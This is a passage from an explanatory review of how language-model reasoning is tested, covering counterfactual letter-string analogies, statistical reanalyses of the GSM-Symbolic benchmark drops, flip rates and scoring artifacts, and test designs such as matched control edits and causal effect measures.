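In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attribute GPT-4's failures to an auxiliary demand. They argue that a solver has to convert the letters of a scrambled alphabet into positions, which requires precise counting, something language models were known to be bad at. If they are right, GPT-4 could have understood the analogy and failed only because it miscounted.

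They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. They recruited 99 people to solve problems with steps of one place and another 97 to solve problems with steps of two, all in Hodel and West's alphabet. Without code, GPT-4 was right 21.7% of the time. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's (p = 0.92).

GPT-4 typically used the tool by writing a short program to look up the position of each letter. It then found, for example, that the last position had increased by two, and applied the same change to the other string. The prompt didn't mention positions or tell it to write code.

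Two further results support the counting explanation. When Webb and colleagues told the version that could run code not to do so, its accuracy was only 22.5%, so the gain came from running code. When they asked ordinary GPT-4 for the distance between two letters at most two places apart in the scrambled alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time. Letting it reason in words helped with the analogies, but not as much as code did.

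GPT-4's remaining mistakes also looked more like people's. The problems often allow more than one rule. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule could be to put the letters in alphabetical order or to swap the second and fourth letters. For h r q a j, the first rule gives j r q a h and the second gives h a q r j, but only the first answer counts as correct. In the published study, 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Without code, 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's in Lewis and Mitchell's data followed such a rule.

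Although GPT-4 matched people when it could use code, it still made 50 errors on 120 problems, an accuracy of 58%, according to the supplement to Webb, Holyoak and Lu's (2024) preprint. It failed all 20 problems that required repairing a faulty sequence, but 16 of those answers followed another valid rule. Counting every answer that followed a valid alternative rule as correct would have raised its accuracy to 78%. People's scores would have risen too, so the comparison might not have changed much, but a good part of what the test measured was whether a solver preferred the same rule as the test's designers.

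In the preprint, GPT-4 also failed nine of the ten problems in which it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. It ran code to measure the step only in the problem it got right, and in the other nine it assumed the step was one. This comparison was unplanned, and ten problems are too few to prove much, but trouble with counting would produce this pattern.

GPT-4 did better because it could use code, not because it had seen Hodel and West's problems in training, although they were public by then. Webb and colleagues tried a newly scrambled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost equally well. An older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the problems appeared, did as poorly without code as the newer one.

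### The answer from Lewis and Mitchell

In a later and larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reject the claim that the puzzles require counting. To see that t becoming n is a step to the next letter, a solver only has to find t in the scrambled alphabet and look at the letter after it, without knowing that t is ninth and n is tenth. They also say that translating the letters into numbers defeats the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed to avoid arithmetic. In their view, the scrambled alphabet tests whether a solver understands what "next" means in an unfamiliar sequence.

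Webb and colleagues reply that good human reasoners also restate unfamiliar problems in familiar terms. GPT-4 worked out how to translate the problem into numbers without help, and they see that as part of solving an analogy. They accept that people don't need to write code to solve one.

The two sides' measurements are compatible because they test different skills, both of which an analogy requires. GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter but could rarely state the distance between two letters. A solver must first compare the two example strings to find that the last letter moved one place, then move the last letter of the new string by the same amount. The distance question tests the first step, and Lewis and Mitchell's check tests only the second. GPT-4 could therefore pass their check and still fail most of the puzzles because it couldn't tell what had changed in the example.

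This makes the counting explanation more plausible, but it also makes the missing skill seem less separate from analogy, because discovering how two things are related is the core of making an analogy. For steps of two places, the solver has to measure a gap, which can fairly be called counting. Steps of one place only require noticing that two letters are neighbours, which is hard to describe as a separate demand. The objection from Lewis and Mitchell is therefore strongest for their own problems, which used steps of one, and weaker for those of Hodel and West. People in the groups that Webb and colleagues tested also found steps of two significantly harder.

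Lewis and Mitchell's larger study also reports a failure that counting can't explain. In a *digit matrix*, the solver completes a grid of numbers. For example, if the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a blank, the answer is 6. The blank is normally in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, people's accuracy went from 72% to 77%, but GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could locate the blank, and did so correctly in all nine positions of a test grid. The edit might have added a different demand, because filling a gap in the middle may be harder for a model trained to continue text than supplying the last item, but nobody in this exchange tested that.

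Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed the scores, with GPT-4 still at 79% and people at 70%. Solving those matrices only required noticing which symbols repeated or combined, not what order they came in. Unfamiliar symbols alone therefore don't confuse GPT-4, and its trouble with strange alphabets probably comes from having to use a new order.

People's advantage also shrank when the letter puzzles got harder. With one added complication, such as doubled letters in the new string, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%. With three complications, both did poorly regardless of the alphabet, with people at 26% and GPT-4 at 20%. An edit can't show much about a method that neither people nor models reliably have.

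### Eight-year-olds and newer models

If using an unfamiliar alphabet were difficult in itself, young children should struggle with it. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave short letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. All of them attempted the same puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

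| Accuracy | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with ordinary letters and much worse with symbols. The children's steady scores suggest that changing the alphabet made the task no harder for people, even those who were far from perfect at the original. But the scores can't show the same for models, which don't read a list the way a child looking at a screen does. The models also had to answer in at most ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to reason in writing, and they couldn't run code.

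Stevenson and colleagues looked for the cause with two simpler tests. One was to find the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. The other tested each of the puzzles' rules separately. Every model could double a symbol in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the alphabet's order. All the models had trouble moving backwards or two places forwards in the symbol alphabet.

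The results fit the counting explanation better for some models than for others. Llama 3.1 had trouble with the symbols both in finding neighbours and in solving analogies, so a missing basic skill could explain its failures. Claude 3.5 was about equally good at finding neighbours in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%, so it must have had trouble discovering the rule or combining the steps.

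None of these studies of stories and alphabets tested a model released after 2024, so it is unclear how the models of 2026 would do on either task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still uses GPT-4 results to describe the debate about theory of mind. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a model could now score well on them because they were in its training data. Ullman expected this and chose not to publish a program for generating more.

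Scrambled alphabets are easier to replace, since anyone can shuffle 26 letters into an order that no model has seen. But GPT-4 could already match people on them by running code, so we would learn little from good results by a newer model with the same tool. A more informative test would give the newer model a new alphabet without letting it run code, and ask it separately to identify the change in the example and to give the answer.

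The explanations in both disputes are more than excuses because they were tested in experiments that could have refuted them. Pi and colleagues supplied the suspected missing step with another minimal edit, and Webb and colleagues supplied the suspected missing skill with a tool. Accuracy stayed low in each team's close control, where Anna recognized only the label in the first and GPT-4 had code but couldn't use it in the second. The explanation that GPT-4 had merely misunderstood the word "transparent" failed, because its accuracy stayed at 20% even when it was told that anyone could see inside the container.

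## How much of the GSM-Symbolic drop survives reanalysis?

A model can score lower on edited questions by luck, even if the edits are natural, the answer keys are right and only the intended feature has changed. To rule this out, a tester has to know how much scores vary by chance. In GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers lowered most models' scores by a few points. Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that scores on the original questions were often more than one standard deviation above the average for the variants. One standard deviation is a weak threshold, and two other teams have since applied stricter ones.

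### One hundred templates, not 5,000 questions

GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, with 50 variants each. If Maya's bakery problem were one of those templates, a model that didn't divide by the size of the bags would fail all 50 variants, but those failures would be evidence of only one weakness.

Survey researchers correct for this kind of repetition by working out how many unrelated questions would give the same precision:

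effective number = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *N* is the number of variants, *m* is the number per template, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a template. ρ is 0 when results on two variants of a template are no more alike than results on any two questions, and 1 when the model solves either all or none of a template's variants, which would make the 5,000 variants equivalent to only 100 questions. The published scores allow a rough estimate of ρ for Gemma2-9B. Its scores on the 50 variant sets had a standard deviation of 2.99 points, while sets of 100 unrelated questions would have produced about 4.07. That implies a ρ of 1 − (2.99 / 4.07)² = 0.46, so the 5,000 variants are equivalent to about 210 unrelated questions.

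The score on the original questions is a bigger source of uncertainty. Each template has only one original, and adding variants does nothing to make that score more precise. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 originals right. Its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar questions, could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for it:

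[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.88, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 80.2% to 93.0%. Phi-3.5-mini's average of 82.1% on the variants falls within this interval.

Mirzadeh and colleagues later added a significance test, but it treated the original score of 88% as exact when comparing it with the 50 variant scores. The standard error is then 3.38 / √50, or about 0.5 points, and the 5.9-point drop is 12 times as large. Including the uncertainty in the 88% raises the standard error to about 3.3 points. This makes the drop only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive testing adds much to their main argument.

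### How much variation chance predicts

Those critics were Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), who reanalysed the published scores in a blog post. They objected first to the claim that the variation between the 50 sets was noteworthy, because that claim leaves no room for slips in arithmetic. They instead treated each answer as a toss of a weighted coin that comes up correct with probability *p*. The standard deviation of a score on 100 questions is then

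√[*p*(1 − *p*) / 100]

If chance alone caused the variation, Phi-3.5-mini's scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 17 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a gap of around 15, slightly less than chance predicts. The difference probably arises because some templates are easy and others hard, which makes a model's scores vary less than they would if it were equally likely to answer every question correctly.

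Ivanova and colleagues also questioned the finding that scores varied more when problems had additional clauses, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. Chance alone also predicts more variation on harder problems, because the variance it produces is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is accuracy, and this grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. But chance doesn't quite account for the figures, because Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points with two more clauses, and chance can produce at most 5.0 with 100 independent questions. Unless those sets held fewer than 100 questions, something else added to the variation.

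They then tested each model's drop with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a difference that large between two groups of right and wrong answers. By convention, a difference is significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. Only three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) did significantly worse on the variants, and one (Llama3-8b) did significantly better.

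Two of those four results may come from errors in the published table. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are base models, trained only to predict text, and each has a version trained further to follow instructions. The table gives each base model exactly the same score on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, 25.6% for the Gemma pair and 74.6% for the Llama pair. When Długosz and colleagues later ran the base models themselves, Gemma-7b's drop almost disappeared, with scores of 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, whereas the published table showed an improvement. The drops for Phi-2 and the Mistral model remained.

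Fisher's test can also miss real drops, because it treats the originals and the variants as unrelated questions. Each variant shares a template with one of the originals, so template difficulty affects both scores equally and shouldn't count as noise. Gemma2-9B's published score on the originals was 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the variant sets, which cover the same 100 templates. That gap would be unusual if the originals were just another variant set, yet the drop was not significant under Fisher's test.

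Ivanova and colleagues found some evidence of a general decline when they analyzed seven of the 25 models together. Models from one family tend to make the same mistakes, so the researchers chose seven that were roughly independent, mostly the largest and latest of each family. The decline was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and the evidence was somewhat weaker when they chose the smallest models instead. They add that a real decline would not show that the models can't reason, since leaked test questions or harder variants could also cause one.

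### Larger numbers in the variants

The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as their example is direct evidence that some variants were harder. It is about a child's toys and asks how many bouncy balls came in a tube. The original question has 62 toys in all and 14 balls in the tube. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question.

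Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this lowers accuracy. They gave two models bare additions, such as 147 + 562, measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and required more carrying, and applied the results to the three sums in the toy problem. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. Harder addition alone would therefore lower its accuracy by 4.5 points on this template, compared with its 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, harder addition would lower accuracy on the template by only 0.8 points.

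The 4.5-point estimate may be too high, even for this template. If Phi-3.5-mini made a mistake in 13% of problems with three small sums, it could hardly have scored 88% on the original questions, many of which need several calculations. It probably adds more reliably when it writes out a solution than when it answers a sum on its own.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem and chose ranges close to the original values, but they had to widen them slightly to get enough variants that met each template's conditions. They concluded that the numbers had not grown significantly. Długosz and colleagues extracted every whole number written in digits from both sets of questions and found that the variants did use larger numbers. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. Their significance test (p <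 0.001) treats all the numbers as independent, but numbers from the same template are not. The 12-point difference doesn't depend on that assumption and can be checked by counting.

An experiment with much larger numbers suggests that number size can greatly affect accuracy. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, made templates from 250 GSM8K training questions. From each template, they generated 1,000 variants with numbers up to 99 and 1,000 with numbers up to 9,999. Llama-3.1-70B scored 97.2% on the original questions, 88.8% on the variants with small numbers and 52.1% on those with large numbers.

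To find out what went wrong, Yang and colleagues had another model replace the numbers in each solution with letters. If the resulting formula matched the template's, the method was right and the mistake was in the calculation.

| Llama-3.1-70B, share of all answers | Original questions | Numbers up to 99 | Numbers up to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, wrong calculation | 1.2% | 7.0% | 39.9% |
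| Wrong method | 1.6% | 4.2% | 8.0% |

Most of the additional errors were in calculation, but wrong methods also became more common. Yang and colleagues conclude that large numbers disrupt the reasoning too. This is less certain, because the conversion into letters failed about 10% of the time. If failed conversions made calculation errors look like wrong methods, they could account for about four of the eight points in the last column, and the rate of wrong methods would hardly differ between small and large numbers. The rise in wrong methods from the originals to the small numbers would remain, though these were training questions that the model could have seen before.

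### A statistical model with a term for each template

Długosz and colleagues made the most thorough check of the GSM-Symbolic results. They reran the main test on 20 of the 25 models, all open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models, mainly because of cost, and one Microsoft model they couldn't get to work. Because they ran the models themselves, they had the result for every question, which Ivanova and colleagues didn't have.

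For each language model, they fitted a *mixed-effects model*:

log odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × *V* + *u*ₜ

*V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so *b* measures the effect of being a variant. The last term, *u*ₜ, is a *random intercept*, which allows each template *t* to be easier or harder than average. An original and its 50 variants share the same *u*ₜ, so a hard template lowers the expected score on both and doesn't distort *b*. The reanalysis refitted the model on 2,000 random redraws of the templates to measure how much *b* depended on which templates were in the benchmark.

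Eight of the 20 language models showed a significant drop. An earlier version of the analysis, which fitted each model once and assumed normally distributed errors, found ten. The team switched methods after some of the single fits did not converge.

They then added a measure of how large a question's numbers are. This digit load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀ *n*

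Each additional digit adds about 1 to the load. Maya's original problem, with 12, 15 and 3, has a load of 2.7, and the version with 4,187, 6,358 and 15 has a load of 8.6. With γ in the model, *b* measures the drop that remains when an original and a variant have equally large numbers.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value of the drop | p-value allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 |
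| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.133 |

Four of the eight drops are no longer significant once the analysis controls for number size, but this doesn't show that number size explains all four. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated effect on the log odds fell by about half, so larger numbers could well explain much of its drop. For Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it, the estimate fell by only about a fifth, and the drops lost significance because their p-values were already close to the threshold.

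Testing 20 models also makes false positives more likely. Even if no model were affected, on average one of the 20 would show a significant difference by chance. After the Holm method, a standard correction for multiple tests, was applied, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

But a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, almost as much as the base version, but its p-value was 0.078. With 100 original questions and a standard error of about 3.3 points, a drop must be about nine points or more for a test to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a three-point drop as reliably would take more than 900 original questions, each with its own template. GSM8K has enough test questions for that, but writing the templates would take a lot of work.

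A small decline seems likely for small models of that period. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result if the models were independent, but many are related and all answered the same 100 originals. If those originals happened to have easy numbers, every model would tend to do worse on the variants, whether or not it had memorized anything. The tests therefore don't show how much of the decline comes from memorized solutions and how much from harder arithmetic.

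### When the models wrote code

Długosz and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing how the eight affected models had to answer. Every test prompt contained eight solved examples. Two new prompts presented the examples as worked solutions in reworded English, and two others presented them as short Python programs. A model that answers with a program like these only has to set up the calculation, because the computer does the arithmetic.

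When the models wrote code, number size no longer had a significant effect on any of them. None of the eight showed a significant drop on the variants with the more structured of the two code prompts, and only Phi-3.5-mini did with the simpler one, barely (p = 0.0495). Phi-2 changed the most, with its accuracy on the variants rising from 39.7% with the original prompt to 63.8% with structured code, about two points below its score on the original questions.

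Rewording the examples in English also removed most of the drops, so arithmetic is not the only possible explanation for them. Only Phi-2 and Gemma-2b still had significant drops with the simple English prompt, and only Phi-2 did with the structured one. Some of these recoveries may be due to chance. The team retested only models that had shown a significant drop, and some of those probably had an unlucky first result, so their drops would tend to shrink on any second measurement. Retesting the other 12 models would have shown how much of the change came from selection.

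The team suggest different weaknesses for several of the models. Phi-2 had large drops with both English prompts but not with code, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2b recovered when the examples listed the given quantities before the solution, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the simple English prompt and to 16% with the structured one, and it often gave no answer. It may have been unable to follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time. The team found no better explanation for the drops in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B than patterns learned in training, because those drops occurred only with the standard wording and didn't depend on number size.

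They present these profiles as hypotheses, and some rest on few answers. Gemma-2b got 21 of the 100 originals right with the simple English prompt and 12 with the structured one, so its recovery came mostly from a lower score on the originals. A model's results may also reflect how often it saw a certain format in training. All 20 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 27 billion parameters, so the results can't show how much of the drop would remain in larger or newer models, though GPT-4o had almost no drop.

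### The distractor drop

Neither reanalysis removes the much larger drop on GSM-NoOp. Długosz and colleagues didn't study its distractor questions. Ivanova and colleagues applied the same statistical tests as before and found that every model did significantly worse on the distractor questions. GPT-4o scored 95 out of 100 on the originals, with a 95% interval from about 89% to 98%. Its score with distractors was 63.1%, far below that interval.

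Ivanova and colleagues considered these the most interesting results in the paper, though the results don't clearly support pattern matching. A good pattern matcher should have been able to copy the solved distractor problems in the prompt, but these didn't help. A significance test also can't show whether an answer key is right, so it can't rule out the explanation in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, where auditing the distractors removed almost all of the drop.

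### Level accuracy, changing answers

A test of average accuracy can also miss an effect completely. If an edit makes a model fail five questions it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same although ten results have changed. The *flip rate* counts changes in both directions, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them:

flip rate = (newly right + newly wrong) / edited questions

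change in accuracy = (newly right − newly wrong) / all questions

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, measured both on logic puzzles with clues typically like "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book". They translated each puzzle into formal logic, changed one operator at a time, such as "right of" to "left of" or "or" to "and", and kept an edit only if a solver program confirmed that the answer was unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash then translated the changed statement back into English. Three annotators checked a sample of 90 statements, and a majority accepted 89 of them.

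Gemma3-27B solved 95 of 117 puzzles from FOLIO, a set of problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from given premises. After one edit to each of 68 puzzles, it solved 96. But 11 of the 68 edited puzzles changed between right and wrong, a flip rate of 16%, so six must have become right and five wrong. On AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from law school admission tests, the model's score rose from 75 correct answers to 76, while 21 of the 98 edited puzzles flipped.

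Thatikonda and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably follow the logical structure of a puzzle. To support that, the flips would have to come from the edits. They generally ran the models with slight randomness in the choice of words (a temperature of 0.1) and report no flip rate for simply asking the same question again. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a question each time, two attempts will disagree with probability

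2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model solves every question 90% of the time, two independent attempts at the same question will differ in correctness 18% of the time, which is more than Gemma3-27B's flip rate on FOLIO. Repeated answers would probably differ less often at the low temperature used, but nobody measured how often. The team tested whether flip rates exceeded 5%, which isn't an estimate of the models' own variability.

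One of their results suggests that randomness was part of the cause. When they used many sampled answers to each puzzle, Gemma3-12B's flip rate after one edit fell from 9.7% to 2.4% on puzzles about the order of objects. Random errors tend to cancel out over many samples, whereas a consistent effect of the edit should remain. But the model also became more accurate, which could also have lowered the flip rate.

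A fair comparison would run the original question twice and the edited question once, all with the same settings. The edit's effect is the flip rate between versions minus the flip rate between the two runs of the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using greedy decoding, but they couldn't control decoding for o1-mini and o1-preview, and noticed that both gave different responses to the same prompt. Some of the variation in those two models' scores would therefore have occurred without any edits.

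Greedy decoding makes the comparison harder in another way. Repeating a prompt should give the same answer, so any edit can appear to have an effect. The natural comparison is with an edit that should be irrelevant to reasoning, such as the extra space that changed GPT-3.5's answer in one of Ullman's stories. If swapping a name changes answers no more often than adding a space, the result gives no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to names.

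Edits that change the correct answer had a clearer effect on FOLIO. Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.6 points after single edits that preserved the answer but fell by 23.3 points after single edits that changed it. Random variation should affect both kinds about equally. The model gave the old answer to 28% of the puzzles whose answer had changed. This could be a sign of memorization, but FOLIO has only three possible answers, so a random error would match the old one half the time. Thatikonda and colleagues also suggest that a puzzle with a new answer may require quite different reasoning.

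### Flips that come from the scoring

Sometimes the model's answer stays the same and only the score changes. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions checks which option the model assigns the highest probability instead of reading its response, so a change in how the options are labelled can affect the result. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

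On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the responses, the standard deviation was half a point. Almost all of the variation came from the scoring, but a tester using the conventional method would have concluded that the model was extremely sensitive to wording. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable when Gemini judged the responses, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

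The scoring method made little difference on MATH, where the conventional program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. GSM-Symbolic's answers are plain numbers, which are even easier to compare, so scoring is unlikely to explain most of its drops. It could still matter for weak models that ignore the expected format. The scoring program in Długosz and colleagues' rerun looked for a sentence giving the final answer and, if it found none, took the last number in the response. Phi-2 also left many questions blank, but only with the original prompt. If it did this more often on the variants, part of its 20-point drop came from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

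Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their human check supports that for average accuracy but less so for individual questions. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some prompts and wrong under others, and for GPT-4.1-mini on MATH the figure was 32%. Twelve prompts give a model many chances to differ, so two particular prompts would disagree much less often. But the models used greedy decoding and people marked the answers, so neither deliberate sampling nor rigid scoring can explain these changes.

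## Test designs that separate faulty items from faulty reasoning

Valid answer keys and a significance test can show that an edit lowered a model's accuracy, but not why. To find the cause, testers need an experiment in which the rival explanations predict different results. Pi and colleagues ran such an experiment by adding the missing inferences to the story about Anna's ice cream. Other designs work for almost any edited question.

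### Matched control edits

A model may do worse on an edited question simply because the text has changed. To rule this out, testers can compare the edit with a *matched control edit*, which changes about as much of the question and leaves it about as difficult but doesn't touch the feature under test. For example, to test whether irrelevant numbers mislead a model, they can add "the bakery opens six days a week" to one copy of Maya's problem and "the bakery opens early on most days", which is just as long but contains no number, to another.

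Imagine that a model solves 90% of 500 original problems, 78% with the number clause and 81% with the control clause. Its accuracy fell by 12 points after the edit of interest, but it also fell by 9 after the control, so

drop due to the number = 12 − 9 = 3 points

The three-point difference between the two clauses could still be noise. Only problems that the model solves with one clause and fails with the other affect the comparison. If it solves 45 problems only with the control clause and 30 only with the number clause, the difference is 15 problems, with a standard error of about √(45 + 30), or 8.7. That is 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The nine-point drop is still a weakness, since a remark about opening hours shouldn't matter, but it isn't evidence that the model defaults to using every number in a problem.

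Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without this comparison, the first result would look like gender bias.

Rewording a sentence probably changes more words than swapping "he" for "she", so that control may have been too strong. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of each medical case's tokens to changing 60%. The researchers therefore aimed, in their main analysis, for paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the edit, to within half a percentage point.

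With these controls, they re-examined a study that had found models sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, all for one small model and one kind of edit, adding exclamations and words such as "really". Gender had no detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase. With only 100 cases and a strict significance threshold, though, the tests could have missed a modest effect.

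Repeating the original question is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. In 14 of 24 comparisons, an edit changed the answers significantly more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the control was a paraphrase. Models can evidently answer one wording consistently and still change their answers after almost any edit to it.

Testers also need to know that their method can detect a real effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the gender terms describing a patient and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, while paraphrasing changed almost no answers. For the smaller model, adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had no significant effect on four of five measures, and the effect on the fifth was barely significant.

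A control paraphrase can also be faulty. If it accidentally changes the meaning, the test counts the model's reasonable response as noise and underestimates the effect of interest. Controls also need to match the edits in more than length. Długosz and colleagues found larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's variants, so a control for those edits would need equally hard arithmetic.

Testers who suspect memorization can remove the familiar wording and keep the logic. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered well-known puzzles to make them trivial, and models often failed them. The models did better when the same trivial logic was put in a different story. If the logic had been too hard, they should have failed both versions. The famous wording is the more likely cause, though the new stories might also have been clearer.

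### Total and direct effects

Changing the numbers in a word problem usually changes the correct answer too. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) separates these two changes with a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The graph splits a problem into its numbers, its operations (such as addition) and the rest of its wording. The numbers and operations determine the correct result, and they should influence the model's answer only through that result. The rest of the wording shouldn't influence the model's answer.

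The *total effect* of the numbers is their influence on the answer by every route. The *direct effect* is the part that doesn't pass through the correct result. Let δ be 1 if the model's answer changes after an edit and 0 if it stays the same. Then:

total effect of the numbers = average δ over all new numbers

direct effect of the numbers = average δ over new numbers that leave the correct result unchanged

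Suppose a problem says that Maya bakes 12 rolls in the morning and 13 in the afternoon, and asks for the total. Replacing this story with one that needs a different operation measures the total effect of the text on the model's answer, while replacing it with another addition story measures the direct effect of the wording.

| Edit | Example | Correct answer | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
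| New numbers, new result | 20 rolls and 14 rolls | 34 | Total effect of the numbers |
| New numbers, same result | 10 rolls and 15 rolls | 25 | Direct effect of the numbers |
| New story, new operation | 12 boxes of 13 pens | 156 | Total effect of the text |
| New story, same operation | 12 trees, then 13 more | 25 | Direct effect of the wording |

A perfect solver would have direct effects of 0 and total effects close to 1. A model that always gave the same answer would have direct and total effects of 0.

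Stolfo and colleagues applied this test to 13 models from 2022 or earlier, using 437 templates with two numbers each. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the total effect of the numbers was only 5.2 percentage points above the direct effect, so the model changed its answer almost as often when it shouldn't have as when it should. For GPT-3 Davinci-003, the gap was 84 points for the numbers and 76 for the text. Davinci-003 is a much larger model, and OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions.

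Davinci-003 did much worse on problems with three numbers. The direct effect of the numbers rose from 0.17 to 0.87, which means that it changed its answer 87% of the time when the correct result hadn't changed. It may have relied on familiar numbers, but bad arithmetic would produce the same pattern. The model has to answer without writing out any steps, and a model that often miscalculates will tend to get different wrong results from different numbers. Measuring the direct effect on bare sums as well would show how much of the 0.87 comes from calculation errors.

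The wording edits were also far from minimal, because each one replaced the whole story. They can show that a model's answers depend on something other than the operation and the numbers, but not whether that is a name, the length of a sentence or the subject. The problems came from public datasets, but the framework assumes that the models weren't trained on them.

### Whether the answer moved the right way

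Editing the original bakery problem so that Maya gives away half of the morning's rolls changes the number of bags she fills from 9 to 7. A model that answers 7 has followed the edit, one that still answers 9 has ignored it, and one that answers 8 has responded to it without working out the consequences. Ordinary marking counts both 8 and 9 as wrong, while a flip rate counts both 7 and 8 as changed answers. *Directional scoring* separates all three by checking whether the answer moved to the value that the edited text implies.

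Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, used directional scoring on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two models that answer questions about medical images. They had GPT-4o-mini edit the reasoning each model had written, not the question, then gave the edited reasoning back to the model and asked for an answer. An edit might change an enlarged heart to a normal one, for example. GPT-4o-mini also recorded the *implied answer*, what a reader would conclude from the edited reasoning alone. An edit counted only if it changed exactly one clinical detail and its implied answer differed from the model's earlier answer.

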